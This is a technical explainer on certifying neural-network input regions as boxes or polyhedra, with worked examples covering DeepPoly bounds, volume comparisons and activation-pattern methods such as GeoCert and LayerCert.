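# Boxes and polyhedra as certified input regions for neural networks

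## What a certified input region is and how a verifier checks one

A certified input region is a set of inputs on which a neural network provably gives one stated answer. A verifier is a program that proves this for every input in the set at once, including inputs nobody has run the network on. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image within a small distance of one picture of a handwritten 7, and the stated answer might be "7". The stated answer could also be "2", in which case the network misclassifies every image in the region.

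Researchers mostly describe these regions as boxes or polyhedra. A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit that don't depend on the other inputs. A polyhedron has flat faces that can tilt in any direction, so it can fit flush against a slanted boundary where a box would leave a gap. Polyhedra take more computing time, because one step of the proof is an optimisation problem for a polyhedron and only a short sum for a box.

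### Networks, attacks and budgets

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through layers of neurons to compute one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of the network is linear, so the difficulty of verification comes from the bend in this function at zero.

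An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the alteration. Most commonly, it is the largest amount by which an attacker may change any single pixel. Under this definition, the allowed images form an L∞ ball, which is a box because each pixel may vary from ε below its original value to ε above it, independently of the other pixels.

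There are too many of these images to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, whose images have 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to test, or about 10^236. An attack algorithm can search the set instead, but Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, points out that a failed search is little evidence that a stronger algorithm would also fail. Defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that new attacks broke many of the defences submitted to one major conference before peer review was finished.

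Certified regions are also useful to attackers. An ordinary attack yields a single image, and existing defences can often make it less effective. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020; conference version 2022), Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues therefore look for connected regions that contain very many images (more than 10^100, for example) and that a verifier has proven to be adversarial throughout. Their method, PARADE, first certifies a box and then a polyhedron around it.

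### Regions, shapes and margins

The adversarial region is the set of all inputs within the budget that the network puts in the wrong target class. (Singh and colleagues instead use the phrase for everything the attacker is allowed to try.) Usually nobody can write this set down. A certified region of adversarial inputs is a subset with a simple description and a proof that it lies inside the adversarial region. The aim is to make this subset large.

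A box is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input j, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j. A polyhedron is defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, each of which may involve many inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4. A box is therefore a polyhedron in which every inequality involves a single input. A bounded polyhedron is also called a polytope.

Boxes are the default input regions in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose robustness problems use boxes as input regions. The first version of the contest's specification language could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, and its developers released a second version in 2026 to fill such gaps.

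To certify a region of either shape, the verifier checks that every margin is positive at every point of the region. A margin is the score of the target class minus the score of one rival class, so a ten-class digit classifier has nine of them. If all the margins are positive, the target class wins everywhere in the region. The target class does not have to be the correct one. To show that an image is safe from attack, the verifier uses the image's correct class as the target and the budget box around the image as the region. To certify a region of attacks, it uses the wrong class as the target. The calculation is the same in both cases, so methods built for defence also work for regions of attacks.

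A network with a single neuron is enough to follow the calculation from start to finish. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each range over [0, 1], and let the budget allow the whole square. The neuron computes z = x1 + x2 − 1 and outputs r = max(0, z). The target class always scores 0.5 and its only rival scores r, so the margin is

m = 0.5 − r.

It is positive exactly where x1 + x2 is below 1.5, so the adversarial region is the unit square with its top right corner cut off. The removed triangle has two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125, so the region has an area of 0.875.

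### Decided and undecided neurons

Nobody can read off the answer like this in a large network. An exact verifier has to consider two cases for each ReLU that might be on or off, so each such ReLU can double the number of combinations to check. Roth notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, which in practice means the known methods can take exponentially long, and that an early exact verifier could need several hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

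Faster verifiers enclose every value the network could compute on the region in a larger, simpler set, and check that set instead. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies a region that lacks the property, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to certify one that has it. The strongest tools extend this method. For example, α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds of the kind described below with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and computes new bounds for each.

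Such proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, which rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that for points extremely close to a decision boundary, the outcome can depend on numerical details of how the network is run. Singh and colleagues designed their verifier, DeepPoly, to be sound for floating-point arithmetic as well.

The verifier goes through the network layer by layer. For each ReLU, it computes numbers l and u such that the ReLU's input z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u everywhere on the region. If l is zero or more, the ReLU is on and its output is z. If u is zero or less, the ReLU is off and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is decided, and the verifier loses no precision because the ReLU is linear on the region. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided and the verifier has to approximate the ReLU. The neuron in the example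 is undecided on the unit square, since x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 1.

### The triangle and DeepPoly's half of it

The tightest way to enclose one undecided ReLU with straight lines comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It consists of three inequalities:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ λz + μ,  with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −l·u/(u − l).

The graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to the origin, then rises to (u, u). The upper line joins these two end points. It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is λ = u/(u − l), and it is zero at z = l, so its intercept is μ = −λl. Together the inequalities define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

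The gap between the ReLU and the triangle's upper line is widest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line is at μ. With l = −1 and u = 1, as in the example, λ and μ are both 0.5. If u were only 0.2 with the same l, μ would drop to about 0.17. A smaller region therefore helps the verifier because it contains fewer points that could make the proof fail and because the approximation on it is tighter.

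DeepPoly is coarser. It keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower bounds, either r ≥ 0 or r ≥ z, because keeping both would produce too many combinations. A neuron in the next layer that adds up p ReLUs with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, and the number would keep growing with depth. DeepPoly chooses the bound that gives the enclosing shape the smaller area, which is ½·u·(u − l) for r ≥ 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for r ≥ z. It therefore uses r ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l, meaning that the neuron is off over at least half of its input interval, and r ≥ z otherwise. Any line r ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 would also be valid. Roth shows that DeepPoly's rule is equivalent to that of CROWN, an ancestor of the 2026 winner. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) counts DeepPoly among the most widely used verifiers of its type.

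### Back-substitution

Each neuron now has a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the previous layer. The verifier works backwards to turn these into bounds in terms of the inputs. To bound a quantity from below, it writes the quantity as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer. It then substitutes the lower bound for each neuron that has a positive weight and the upper bound for each neuron that has a negative weight. It repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain. The result is a linear lower bound a·x + b that holds throughout the region, where x is the list of inputs, a holds one coefficient per input and b is a constant. For an upper bound, it swaps the two substitutions.

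An example from Singh and colleagues shows how back-substitution to the inputs can give a tighter bound. Two inputs p and q lie between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives p + q, another receives p − q, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs. Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so a verifier that used only these limits would compute an upper bound of 4 for the total. Back-substitution instead adds the ReLUs' upper lines, 0.5(p + q) + 1 and 0.5(p − q) + 1. The q terms cancel, leaving p + 2, so the total is at most 3 because p is at most 1.

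The true maximum is 2, so DeepPoly's bound is still loose. A property such as "the total stays below 2.5" would hold on the whole region, but DeepPoly would fail to prove it. The full triangle would not help here because it has the same upper line.

Cancellation is also why verifiers treat a margin as one extra neuron instead of subtracting separately computed bounds on two scores. In the same example network, separate bounds only guarantee that the difference between the two output scores is at least −1. Back-substituting the difference as a whole guarantees that it is at least 1, which completes the proof.

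For the one-neuron network the procedure takes two lines. The margin m = 0.5 − r contains r with a negative weight, so its lower bound needs the upper line r ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. That gives m ≥ −0.5z, and putting in z = x1 + x2 − 1 gives

m ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2).

### The last step, on a box and on a polyhedron

Finally, the verifier finds the smallest value of a·x + b on the region. If this value is positive for every margin, the region is certified.

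On a box the answer has a closed form. Since each input moves independently, one can push each to its own worst value: the lower limit where its coefficient is positive, the upper limit where it is negative. As a formula,

min (a·x + b) = Σ_j [ max(0, a_j)·l_j + min(0, a_j)·u_j ] + b.

This takes about one multiplication per input. For the budget box around an image x0, the formula simplifies to a·x0 + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) includes a version that also covers other kinds of ball.

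On the unit square, both coefficients in the example are −0.5, so the bound is lowest when both inputs are at their upper limit of 1, where it equals 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Certification correctly fails, because the true margin at (1, 1) is also −0.5. Elsewhere, though, the bound is too low. At (0.6, 0.6), for example, the true margin is 0.3 but the bound is −0.1. The bound is positive only where x1 + x2 is below 1, which is half of the square, although seven eighths of the square is adversarial.

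The proof succeeds on a smaller box, where both inputs range from 0 to 0.6. There z lies between −1 and 0.2, the slope and the intercept both shrink to one sixth, and the bound becomes m ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/6. The minimum of this bound over the box is 0.3, so the box is certified.

Adding the inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4 to the unit square gives a polyhedron that lies wholly inside the adversarial region. The method for boxes sets both inputs to 1, but the new inequality excludes that point. Raising one input may now force the other down. Minimizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program (LP), and this one is small enough to solve by eye. The largest value of x1 + x2 is 1.4, so z is at most 0.4, the slope is 2/7, and the margin is at least 0.5 − (2/7)·1.4 = 0.1. An LP with hundreds of inputs and many slanted faces needs a solver.

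The solver also has to run far more often than once per margin. The triangle needs l and u for every undecided neuron, and each is the minimum or maximum of a linear bound over the region. Dimitrov and colleagues say that running DeepPoly on a polyhedron takes two LPs per neuron, which they call potentially prohibitive for large networks. The largest network in their experiments has 62,464 neurons, so a single pass would take about 125,000 LPs if none could be skipped.

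These LPs over the inputs differ from the LP formed by the network's weights and the triangle inequalities of all neurons together, which has at least one variable for every neuron. Wong and Kolter judged it impractical to solve that LP by standard methods for every image and every rival class, even with a box as the input region, and instead computed a guaranteed lower bound on its optimal value. Back-substitution also avoids solving it exactly. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate way of solving such programs, and as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly's analysis. On a box, then, back-substitution takes most of the computation and the final minimum takes very little. On a polyhedron, the verifier must solve the LPs over the inputs as well as back-substitute, unless it can bound the neurons without solving an LP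 for each, as methods from 2023 to 2026 do.

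## Why a box holds less than a polyhedron when the boundary is slanted

In the one-neuron example, the adversarial region is the part of the unit square where x1 + x2 is below 1.5, and its area is 0.875. The largest box inside it has its lower corner at (0, 0), because reducing a lower limit enlarges the box without moving it towards the boundary. Its upper corner (u1, u2) must satisfy u1 + u2 < 1.5, since the margin is zero at exactly 1.5, but the areas here are calculated with the sum equal to 1.5 for simplicity. The box's area is u1·u2, which for a fixed sum is largest when u1 and u2 are equal, so the best box lets both inputs range from 0 to 0.75. Its area is 0.5625, about 64% of the region. A box that keeps the full range of x1 must limit x2 to the range 0 to 0.5, which gives an area of 0.5.

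The polyhedron with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4 has an area of 0.82, which is more than any box can have, and moving the inequality out to 1.5 would give the whole region. Boxes are smaller only because of their shape, not because of the verifier's precision. For any s between 1 and 1.5, z ranges from −1 to s − 1 on both the square cut off at x1 + x2 ≤ s and the box whose inputs both range from 0 to s/2. DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − s for both shapes, so it certifies both for every s below 1.5.

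### From 2 inputs to 784

With more inputs, the gap can become very large. Consider the part of the n-dimensional unit cube where the inputs sum to at most n/2. If each input is a pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white, this region contains the images whose average brightness is at most 1/2. Its volume is 1/2, because replacing every x_j with 1 − x_j swaps it with the part of the cube where the inputs sum to at least n/2.

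The largest box in this region again starts at zero, so its volume is the product of its upper limits u1, …, un. Its upper corner must lie in the region, so these limits average at most 1/2. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the nth root of a product of non-negative numbers is never more than their average:

(u1 · u2 · … · un)^(1/n) ≤ (u1 + u2 + … + un)/n ≤ 1/2.

Raising both ends of the inequality to the nth power shows that the box's volume is at most 2^−n, and the box with every limit at 1/2 has exactly this volume. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this maximum is about 10^−236.

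Each of the 784 pixels in this box keeps half of its range, so the box fills only (1/2)^784 of the cube. An image drawn at random from the cube has an even chance of falling in the region, but it falls in the box only if every pixel is darker than mid-grey.

The same argument works for the simplex, the region where no input is negative and the inputs sum to at most 1. Its volume is 1/n!. The upper limits of a box inside it average at most 1/n, so the largest box has volume n^−n and fills a fraction n!/n^n of the simplex.

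The largest box misses far less of the region's volume when the slanted face only cuts off a corner. With n inputs, the running example becomes the part of the cube where the inputs sum to at most n − 0.5. The largest box in this region has an upper limit of 1 − 0.5/n on every input. Its volume, (1 − 0.5/n)^n, approaches e^−0.5, or about 0.61, as n grows, while the volume of the missing corner approaches zero. The table gives the share of each region's volume that the largest box holds.

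| Region | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with one corner clipped (sum at most n − 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Half of the cube (sum at most n/2) | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2 · 10^−236 |
| Simplex (sum at most 1) | 0.5 | 0.00036 | 2 · 10^−339 |

### Why the box loses so much

The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are both adversarial in the two-input example. Any box that contains them also contains (1, 1), because its limits for x1 are the same whatever the value of x2. But (1, 1) is not adversarial, so no certified box can contain both points. In n dimensions, a box that contains two points also contains every point that takes each coordinate from one or the other, up to 2^n points in all. If any of these points is not adversarial, the box cannot be certified.

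The inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 lets x1 rise to 1 as long as x2 stays at or below 0.5, and vice versa. A polyhedron can make the limit on one input depend on another in this way. A box bounds each input separately, so it must be safe even when every input takes its worst value at once.

Tilting the box would remove part of the problem. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) collects the known guarantees on how much of a convex set a rectangle can fill. Radziszewski proved that every convex polygon contains a rectangle with at least half of its area, and Hadwiger proved that a convex body in n dimensions contains an n-dimensional rectangle with at least 1/n^n of its volume. Both results assume that the rectangle can point in any direction. The sides of a tilted rectangle limit combinations of inputs instead of single inputs, so it is a polyhedron and not a box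 in the sense used here.

Axis-aligned boxes have no guarantee of this kind, even with two inputs. For example, the diagonal strip of the unit square where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.01 has an area of 0.0199. The width and height of a box inside the strip can add up to at most 0.02, so the largest box measures 0.01 by 0.01 and holds about half a percent of the strip's area. This share approaches zero as the strip narrows.

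### When the two shapes nearly tie

If the boundary runs almost parallel to an axis, a polyhedron with a slanted face holds only a little more than a box. For example, the part of the unit square where x1 + 0.1·x2 ≤ 0.6 has an area of 0.55. A box that keeps the full range of x2 and stops x1 at 0.5 has an area of 0.5, or 91% of the region.

But slight tilts add up over many inputs. Suppose the limit on x1 is 0.9 when the other 783 pixels are all black, and falls by 0.001 times the value of each one. Over the cube, the limit averages about 0.51, which is also the volume of the region. A box that keeps the full range of the other pixels has to allow for all 783 being white at once, which lowers its limit on x1 to 0.117. This box holds only 23% of the region, yet it is the largest that fits, because narrowing the range of the other pixels would lose more volume than it gains.

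A polyhedron also gains little if the boundary depends on few inputs. If we add 782 pixels that don't affect the margin to the two-input example, the box still holds 64% of the region, because both shapes keep the full range of the new pixels. The polyhedron's advantage depends on how many inputs trade off against each other across the whole boundary, rather than how many appear in any one face. If the 784 pixels formed 392 pairs, each with its own limit of 1.5 on the sum, every face would involve just two inputs. The best box would hold 9/14, or 64%, of the region for each pair, but only (9/14)^392, or about 6 · 10^−76, of the whole region.

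### Volume and the number of images

Volume is a natural measure for these proofs but an awkward one for images, because it depends on the unit of brightness. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every volume in 784 dimensions by about 10^1887. Ratios between volumes stay the same, but a single volume means little. Dimitrov and colleagues instead report how many concrete images a region contains. An ordinary image file stores each brightness as one of 256 levels, so a pixel with limits l and u (on the scale from 0 to 1) can take every whole-number level from 255·l to 255·u. The count for a box is the product of the number of levels available to each pixel.

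A box with a tiny volume can still hold a huge number of images. Dimitrov and colleagues set the budget ε to 0.008, or about two brightness levels in either direction, for their largest network, which classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values can then take at most five levels, so the whole budget box can hold up to 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147, even though its volume is at most about 10^−5517.

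A box has zero volume as soon as one pixel is fixed, because its volume is the product of its side lengths and the side for that pixel has length zero. The box may still contain many images. If 10 of the 784 pixels are fixed at values that an image file can store, and each of the other 774 can take four levels, the box contains 4^774 images, or about 10^466.

Boxes with fixed pixels do occur in practice. When PARADE shrinks a box that failed certification, it has to raise the minimum of a linear bound a·x + b by a certain amount. For changes in pixel brightness, it does this while keeping the sum of the widths as large as possible. Removing a unit of width from pixel j raises the minimum by |a_j|, so the best solution shrinks the pixels with the largest |a_j| first, down to zero width, and leaves most of the others unchanged. For rotations, scalings and other geometric changes, a region has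 only three or four parameters, and Dimitrov and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the volume instead. This logarithm falls without limit as any width approaches zero, so maximising it favours ranges of roughly equal size.

Boxes still hold less when we count images instead of measuring area. If both inputs of the running example could take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the adversarial region would contain 19 of the 25 possible points. The best box would contain 12 of those 19, or 63%, close to the 64% for areas.

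### Measuring a polyhedron

Computing a box's volume takes one multiplication per input, but polyhedra have no comparable formula. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing the volume exactly is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polyhedron is given by its faces or its corners. The permanent is the determinant with its minus signs changed to plus signs. For a matrix of zeros and ones, it counts the ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, which means an efficient method would also solve every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows efficient methods in general. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) also credit Khachiyan with the result on volume.

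Computing a polytope's volume exactly is hard when the number of inputs, and so the dimension, can grow. *Volume*, an entry in an online list of computational problems on polytopes, lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time for any fixed dimension. It also describes a randomised algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that approximates the volume. With a probability of at least 3/4, the algorithm's answer is within any chosen relative error of the true volume. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the polytope's description and the inverse of that error.

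Some of the methods from 2023 to 2026 estimate volumes by sampling. The simplest way is to draw random points from a box around the polyhedron and count the share that satisfies all the inequalities. This works well for half of the cube, because about half the points land inside it. For a simplex with 10 inputs, only about one point in 3.6 million lands inside, and for one with 784 inputs, no feasible number of samples would produce any that do.

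Two boxes can also bound the size of a polyhedron. A box inside it gives a lower bound, and a box around it gives an upper bound. *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) uses such a pair for PARADE's polyhedra because exactly counting the images in a polyhedron is computationally hard.

The tightest outer box takes two linear programs per input, one for the smallest value of that input on the polyhedron and one for the largest. An inner box has to satisfy every inequality of the polyhedron at all of its corners. There may be 2^n corners, but only the worst one matters for each inequality. If face i of the polyhedron is the inequality Σ_j A_ij·x_j ≤ b_i, the box lies on the correct side of it exactly when

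Σ_j [ max(0, A_ij)·u_j + min(0, A_ij)·l_j ] ≤ b_i.

This is the closed form for a box from the verifier's last step, with a maximum in place of the minimum. It is linear in the limits l and u, so finding the largest inner box by maximising the sum of the logarithms of its widths is a convex problem with 2n unknowns and one such condition per face. The Python library wmpy solves the problem in this form, and Behroozi analyses an algorithm for it that also handles curved convex sets. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear program to find an inner box. Because its objective must be linear, the program cannot maximise volume, and the box it finds may not be the largest. PARADE's polyhedra for changes in pixel brightness need no such search, because each contains a certified box by construction.

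These bounds can be very far apart. The tightest outer box around half of the 784-dimensional cube is the whole cube, since any single pixel can be white if enough others are dark. The inner and outer boxes therefore bound the volume between 10^−236 and 1, and the true volume, 1/2, is close to the upper bound. For the simplex with 10 inputs, the bounds are 10^−10 and 1, and the true volume, about 2.8 · 10^−7, is closer to the lower bound on a logarithmic scale.

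Using several boxes narrows the gap. In *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003) look for one collection of boxes inside a polytope and another that covers it, while keeping both the volume error and the number of boxes small. Their recursive method places a box, then repeats the process on the remaining pieces. In the two-input example, adding a box of 0.25 by 0.5 on each side of the 0.75 square raises the total area from 0.5625 to 0.8125, or 93% of the region. With hundreds of inputs, the number of boxes can become impractically large. No box inside half of the 784-dimensional cube has a volume above 2^−784, so filling that region would take at least 2^783 boxes.

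## 2018 to 2019: polytopes from fixed activation patterns, and boxes with unequal sides

A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes. Inside each one, no neuron switches between on and off, so the network is linear and a verifier can work without approximation. Around 2019, several groups used these polytopes to certify inputs. The polytopes are usually tiny, and most of the methods below try to work around their small size. One group used boxes instead and gave each input dimension its own width.

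### One activation pattern, one polytope

An activation pattern states which ReLUs are on and which are off. The first layer computes z1 = W1·x + b1, where W1 holds its weights and b1 its biases. Each neuron that the pattern marks as on adds the inequality z ≥ 0, and each neuron marked as off adds z ≤ 0. The layer passes on D1·z1, where D1 is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The second layer therefore computes W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2, which is again linear in the inputs, so its neurons add inequalities of the same kind. In layer k, the sums are V_k·x + a_k, with

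V_k = W_k·D_(k−1)·V_(k−1),  a_k = W_k·D_(k−1)·a_(k−1) + b_k,

starting from V_1 = W1 and a_1 = b1.

A network with N neurons gives N inequalities, which define a polytope together with the limits on the inputs. Each margin is a single linear function on this polytope. With K classes, K − 1 further inequalities select exactly the part where the target class scores highest. That part is certified by construction, without any LPs to bound the neurons.

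In the running example, "neuron off" means x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The rival class scores 0 there, so the margin is 0.5 and the whole triangle, with an area of 0.5, is adversarial. "Neuron on" means x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and the margin 1.5 − x1 − x2 is positive on a strip with an area of 0.375. Together the two pieces cover the full area of 0.875, but each is smaller than the best box, which has an area of 0.5625 and lies partly in both.

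N neurons have 2^N possible activation patterns, although many may match no input. A single layer of 20 neurons has 1,048,576 patterns, but if the network has two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 pieces. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the layer, every pattern can occur. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, report that the best known bounds on the maximum number of pieces in a deep network are exponential in the number of neurons.

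### Distances inside one polytope

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, used the polytope around an input x to bound how far an attacker has to move it. They compute the distance d_B from x to the nearest face of the polytope, where a neuron switches. They also compute d_D, the distance to the nearest plane on which a margin is zero, as if the polytope's linear formula held everywhere. If the budget limits the change to any single pixel, the distance from x to a plane v·x + a = 0 is

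|v·x + a| / Σ_j |v_j|.

If d_D is at most d_B, the formula is valid up to the decision boundary, and d_D is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. If d_B is smaller, the network's answer cannot change before the input reaches the nearest face, so d_B is a guaranteed lower bound on that distance.

At (0.3, 0.3) in the running example, z is −0.4 and the nearest face is 0.4/2 = 0.2 away. The margin is constant in this polytope, so d_D is infinite and the certificate is a box reaching 0.2 in each direction, although the true decision boundary is 0.45 away. At (0.7, 0.7), the nearest face is again 0.2 away, but the margin reaches zero within the polytope, at a distance of 0.05, so the certified distance of 0.05 is exact.

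For ordinarily trained networks the exact case is rare. Croce and colleagues tested fully connected networks with one layer of 1,024 hidden neurons, measuring distance with the Euclidean norm. The exact case applied to 0.02% of MNIST test images, 0.37% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 1.12% of German traffic signs. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

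max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The penalty pushes faces and decision boundaries away from each training image until they are at least γ_B and γ_D away, respectively. With the penalty, the shares rose to 0.2% for MNIST, 11% for Fashion-MNIST and over 99% for traffic signs, but in convolutional networks they stayed below 0.1% on all three datasets.

Pushing the faces away also helps other verifiers, because it leaves more neurons decided on the budget box. Croce and colleagues gave an exact solver two minutes per image on a convolutional MNIST network. When the network was trained without the penalty, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and settled at most 1% of them. With the penalty, it settled at least 99.3% in 35 to 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's weight.

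In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) judged the certificates from single polytopes trivial in practice, because the polytopes are very small even in robust networks. That fits the results for ordinary and convolutional networks, but it is too strong for the traffic-sign networks. The average lower bound for the one-layer traffic-sign network was 0.69 with the penalty, the same as with Wong and Kolter's method. On MNIST, the average was 0.22 with the penalty and 0.69 with Wong and Kolter's method, and searching up to five neighbouring polytopes raised the 0.22 only to 0.29.

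### The polyhedral envelope

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk replaced the activation pattern with the linear bounds that a verifier already computes. An ordinary verifier fails if the lower bound a·x + b on some margin is not positive everywhere on the budget box. But the bounds are valid throughout the box, so the network correctly classifies every point in it where all K − 1 bounds are positive. These points form a polyhedron, called the polyhedral envelope. It needs only K − 1 inequalities besides the limits of the box, and it can cross many activation patterns.

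In the running example, suppose both inputs range from 0 to 0.8. Then z lies between −1 and 0.6, the slope of the upper line is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, and the margin satisfies

m ≥ 0.5 − 0.375(x1 + x2).

The bound is −0.1 at the upper corner, so an ordinary verifier certifies nothing. The envelope keeps the part of the square where x1 + x2 is below 4/3. This region has an area of 0.604, larger than that of the best box, and finding it took one pass of back-substitution and no LP. Starting from a larger box does not always help. On the whole unit square, the bound is looser and leaves only x1 + x2 < 1, the same triangle where the neuron is off.

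Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk mainly use the envelope to certify a distance. If the budget is ε and the nearest plane of the envelope is d away, no adversarial example lies within the smaller of ε and d. Around (0.4, 0.4) with a budget of 0.4, the plane is 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 away, so all inputs within 0.27 are safe even though the check at 0.4 failed (the true distance is 0.35). This speeds up the binary search for the largest budget that can be certified, because a failed check now gives a safe distance that raises the lower limit of the search, as well as lowering the upper limit.

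Reducing the envelope to a distance loses its slanted faces. In the example, the inputs within 0.27 of the centre form a box with an area of 0.28, less than half the envelope's area.

### Joining neighbouring polytopes

The lower bound d_B extends only to the nearest face of the polytope, although the network often gives the same answer on the other side. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that searches through neighbouring polytopes until it reaches the decision boundary. It finds the largest ball around an input on which the answer stays the same.

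Jordan and colleagues proved that the boundary of a union of a ReLU network's polytopes stays simple because the polytopes form a polyhedral complex, meaning that any two that meet share a complete face, edge or corner. In general, a union of polytopes can have a very complicated boundary, even if each polytope is simple. If the polytopes in the network's union have M inequalities in total, its boundary has at most M flat pieces. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, one LP computes the distance to each piece. Except for special choices of weights, exactly one neuron switches at a face between two polytopes, so the algorithm gets the neighbour's inequalities by flipping one entry of the activation pattern.

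GeoCert keeps a list of polytope faces sorted by distance from the input, starting with the faces of the polytope that contains the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest face from the list. If that face belongs to the decision boundary, GeoCert returns its distance. Otherwise, it enters the polytope behind the face and adds that polytope's faces to the list. The distance to the latest face taken is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a user who runs out of time still has a certificate.

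From (0.3, 0.3) in the running example, the nearest face is x1 + x2 = 1, at a distance of 0.2. Beyond that face the neuron is on, and the decision boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 is 0.45 from the starting point. GeoCert therefore certifies every input within 0.45. Inside the unit square, this gives a box where both inputs range from 0 to 0.75, which happens to be the largest box in the adversarial region. From most other starting points the box would be smaller, because it has to be centred on the input and equally wide in all directions.

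An upper bound on the distance, such as the distance to a known adversarial example, avoids many LPs because the search can stay within a box of that size around the input. The search can skip the LPs for planes that don't intersect this box and for faces of neurons that are always active or always inactive on it.

LayerCert, the algorithm of Lim and colleagues, searches the same polytopes as GeoCert but builds their activation patterns layer by layer. The network's first layer divides the input space along planes, and later layers divide each piece further. LayerCert starts with patterns that cover only the first layer. It repeatedly takes the nearest piece from a queue, then adds to the queue that piece's neighbours at the current layer and the part of it closest to the input at the next layer. It reaches complete patterns in the same order of distance as GeoCert. Lim and colleagues proved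 that, apart from certain ties in distance, LayerCert never solves more optimisation problems than GeoCert. Each problem it solves also corresponds to a different one of GeoCert's, with the same inequalities or fewer.

Working with partial patterns also lets LayerCert discard many polytopes at once. If quick interval bounds show that a piece contains no decision boundary within the current search distance, LayerCert drops the piece and every polytope inside it. It can also use a linear lower bound on the margin, as the polyhedral envelope does. The decision boundary can only lie in the half-space where this bound is zero or negative, so the search can start at the edge of that half-space instead of at the input.

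Lim and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 12 small networks that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 100 images for each network. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert solved about 3,300 LPs and took 212 seconds per image on average. LayerCert took 63 seconds without the two shortcuts. With both, it took 23 seconds and solved about 610 LPs. On three layers of 50 neurons, GeoCert averaged 410 seconds and LayerCert 128, but every method reached the 30-minute limit on at least one image. The networks in this comparison had only two classes and at most 200 hidden neurons, far fewer than the tens of thousands in the networks on which PARADE later ran.

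### Fixing only some of the neurons

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* enlarges a single polytope by removing inequalities that are unnecessary for the proof. The resulting pattern fixes some neurons as on or off and lets the rest be either. The region it describes is not always convex. For example, a second-layer neuron that receives max(0, p) + max(0, q) − 1 from two inputs p and q is on at (1.2, −1) and (−1, 1.2) but off at their midpoint (0.1, 0.1), so the inputs that turn it on do not form a polyhedron.

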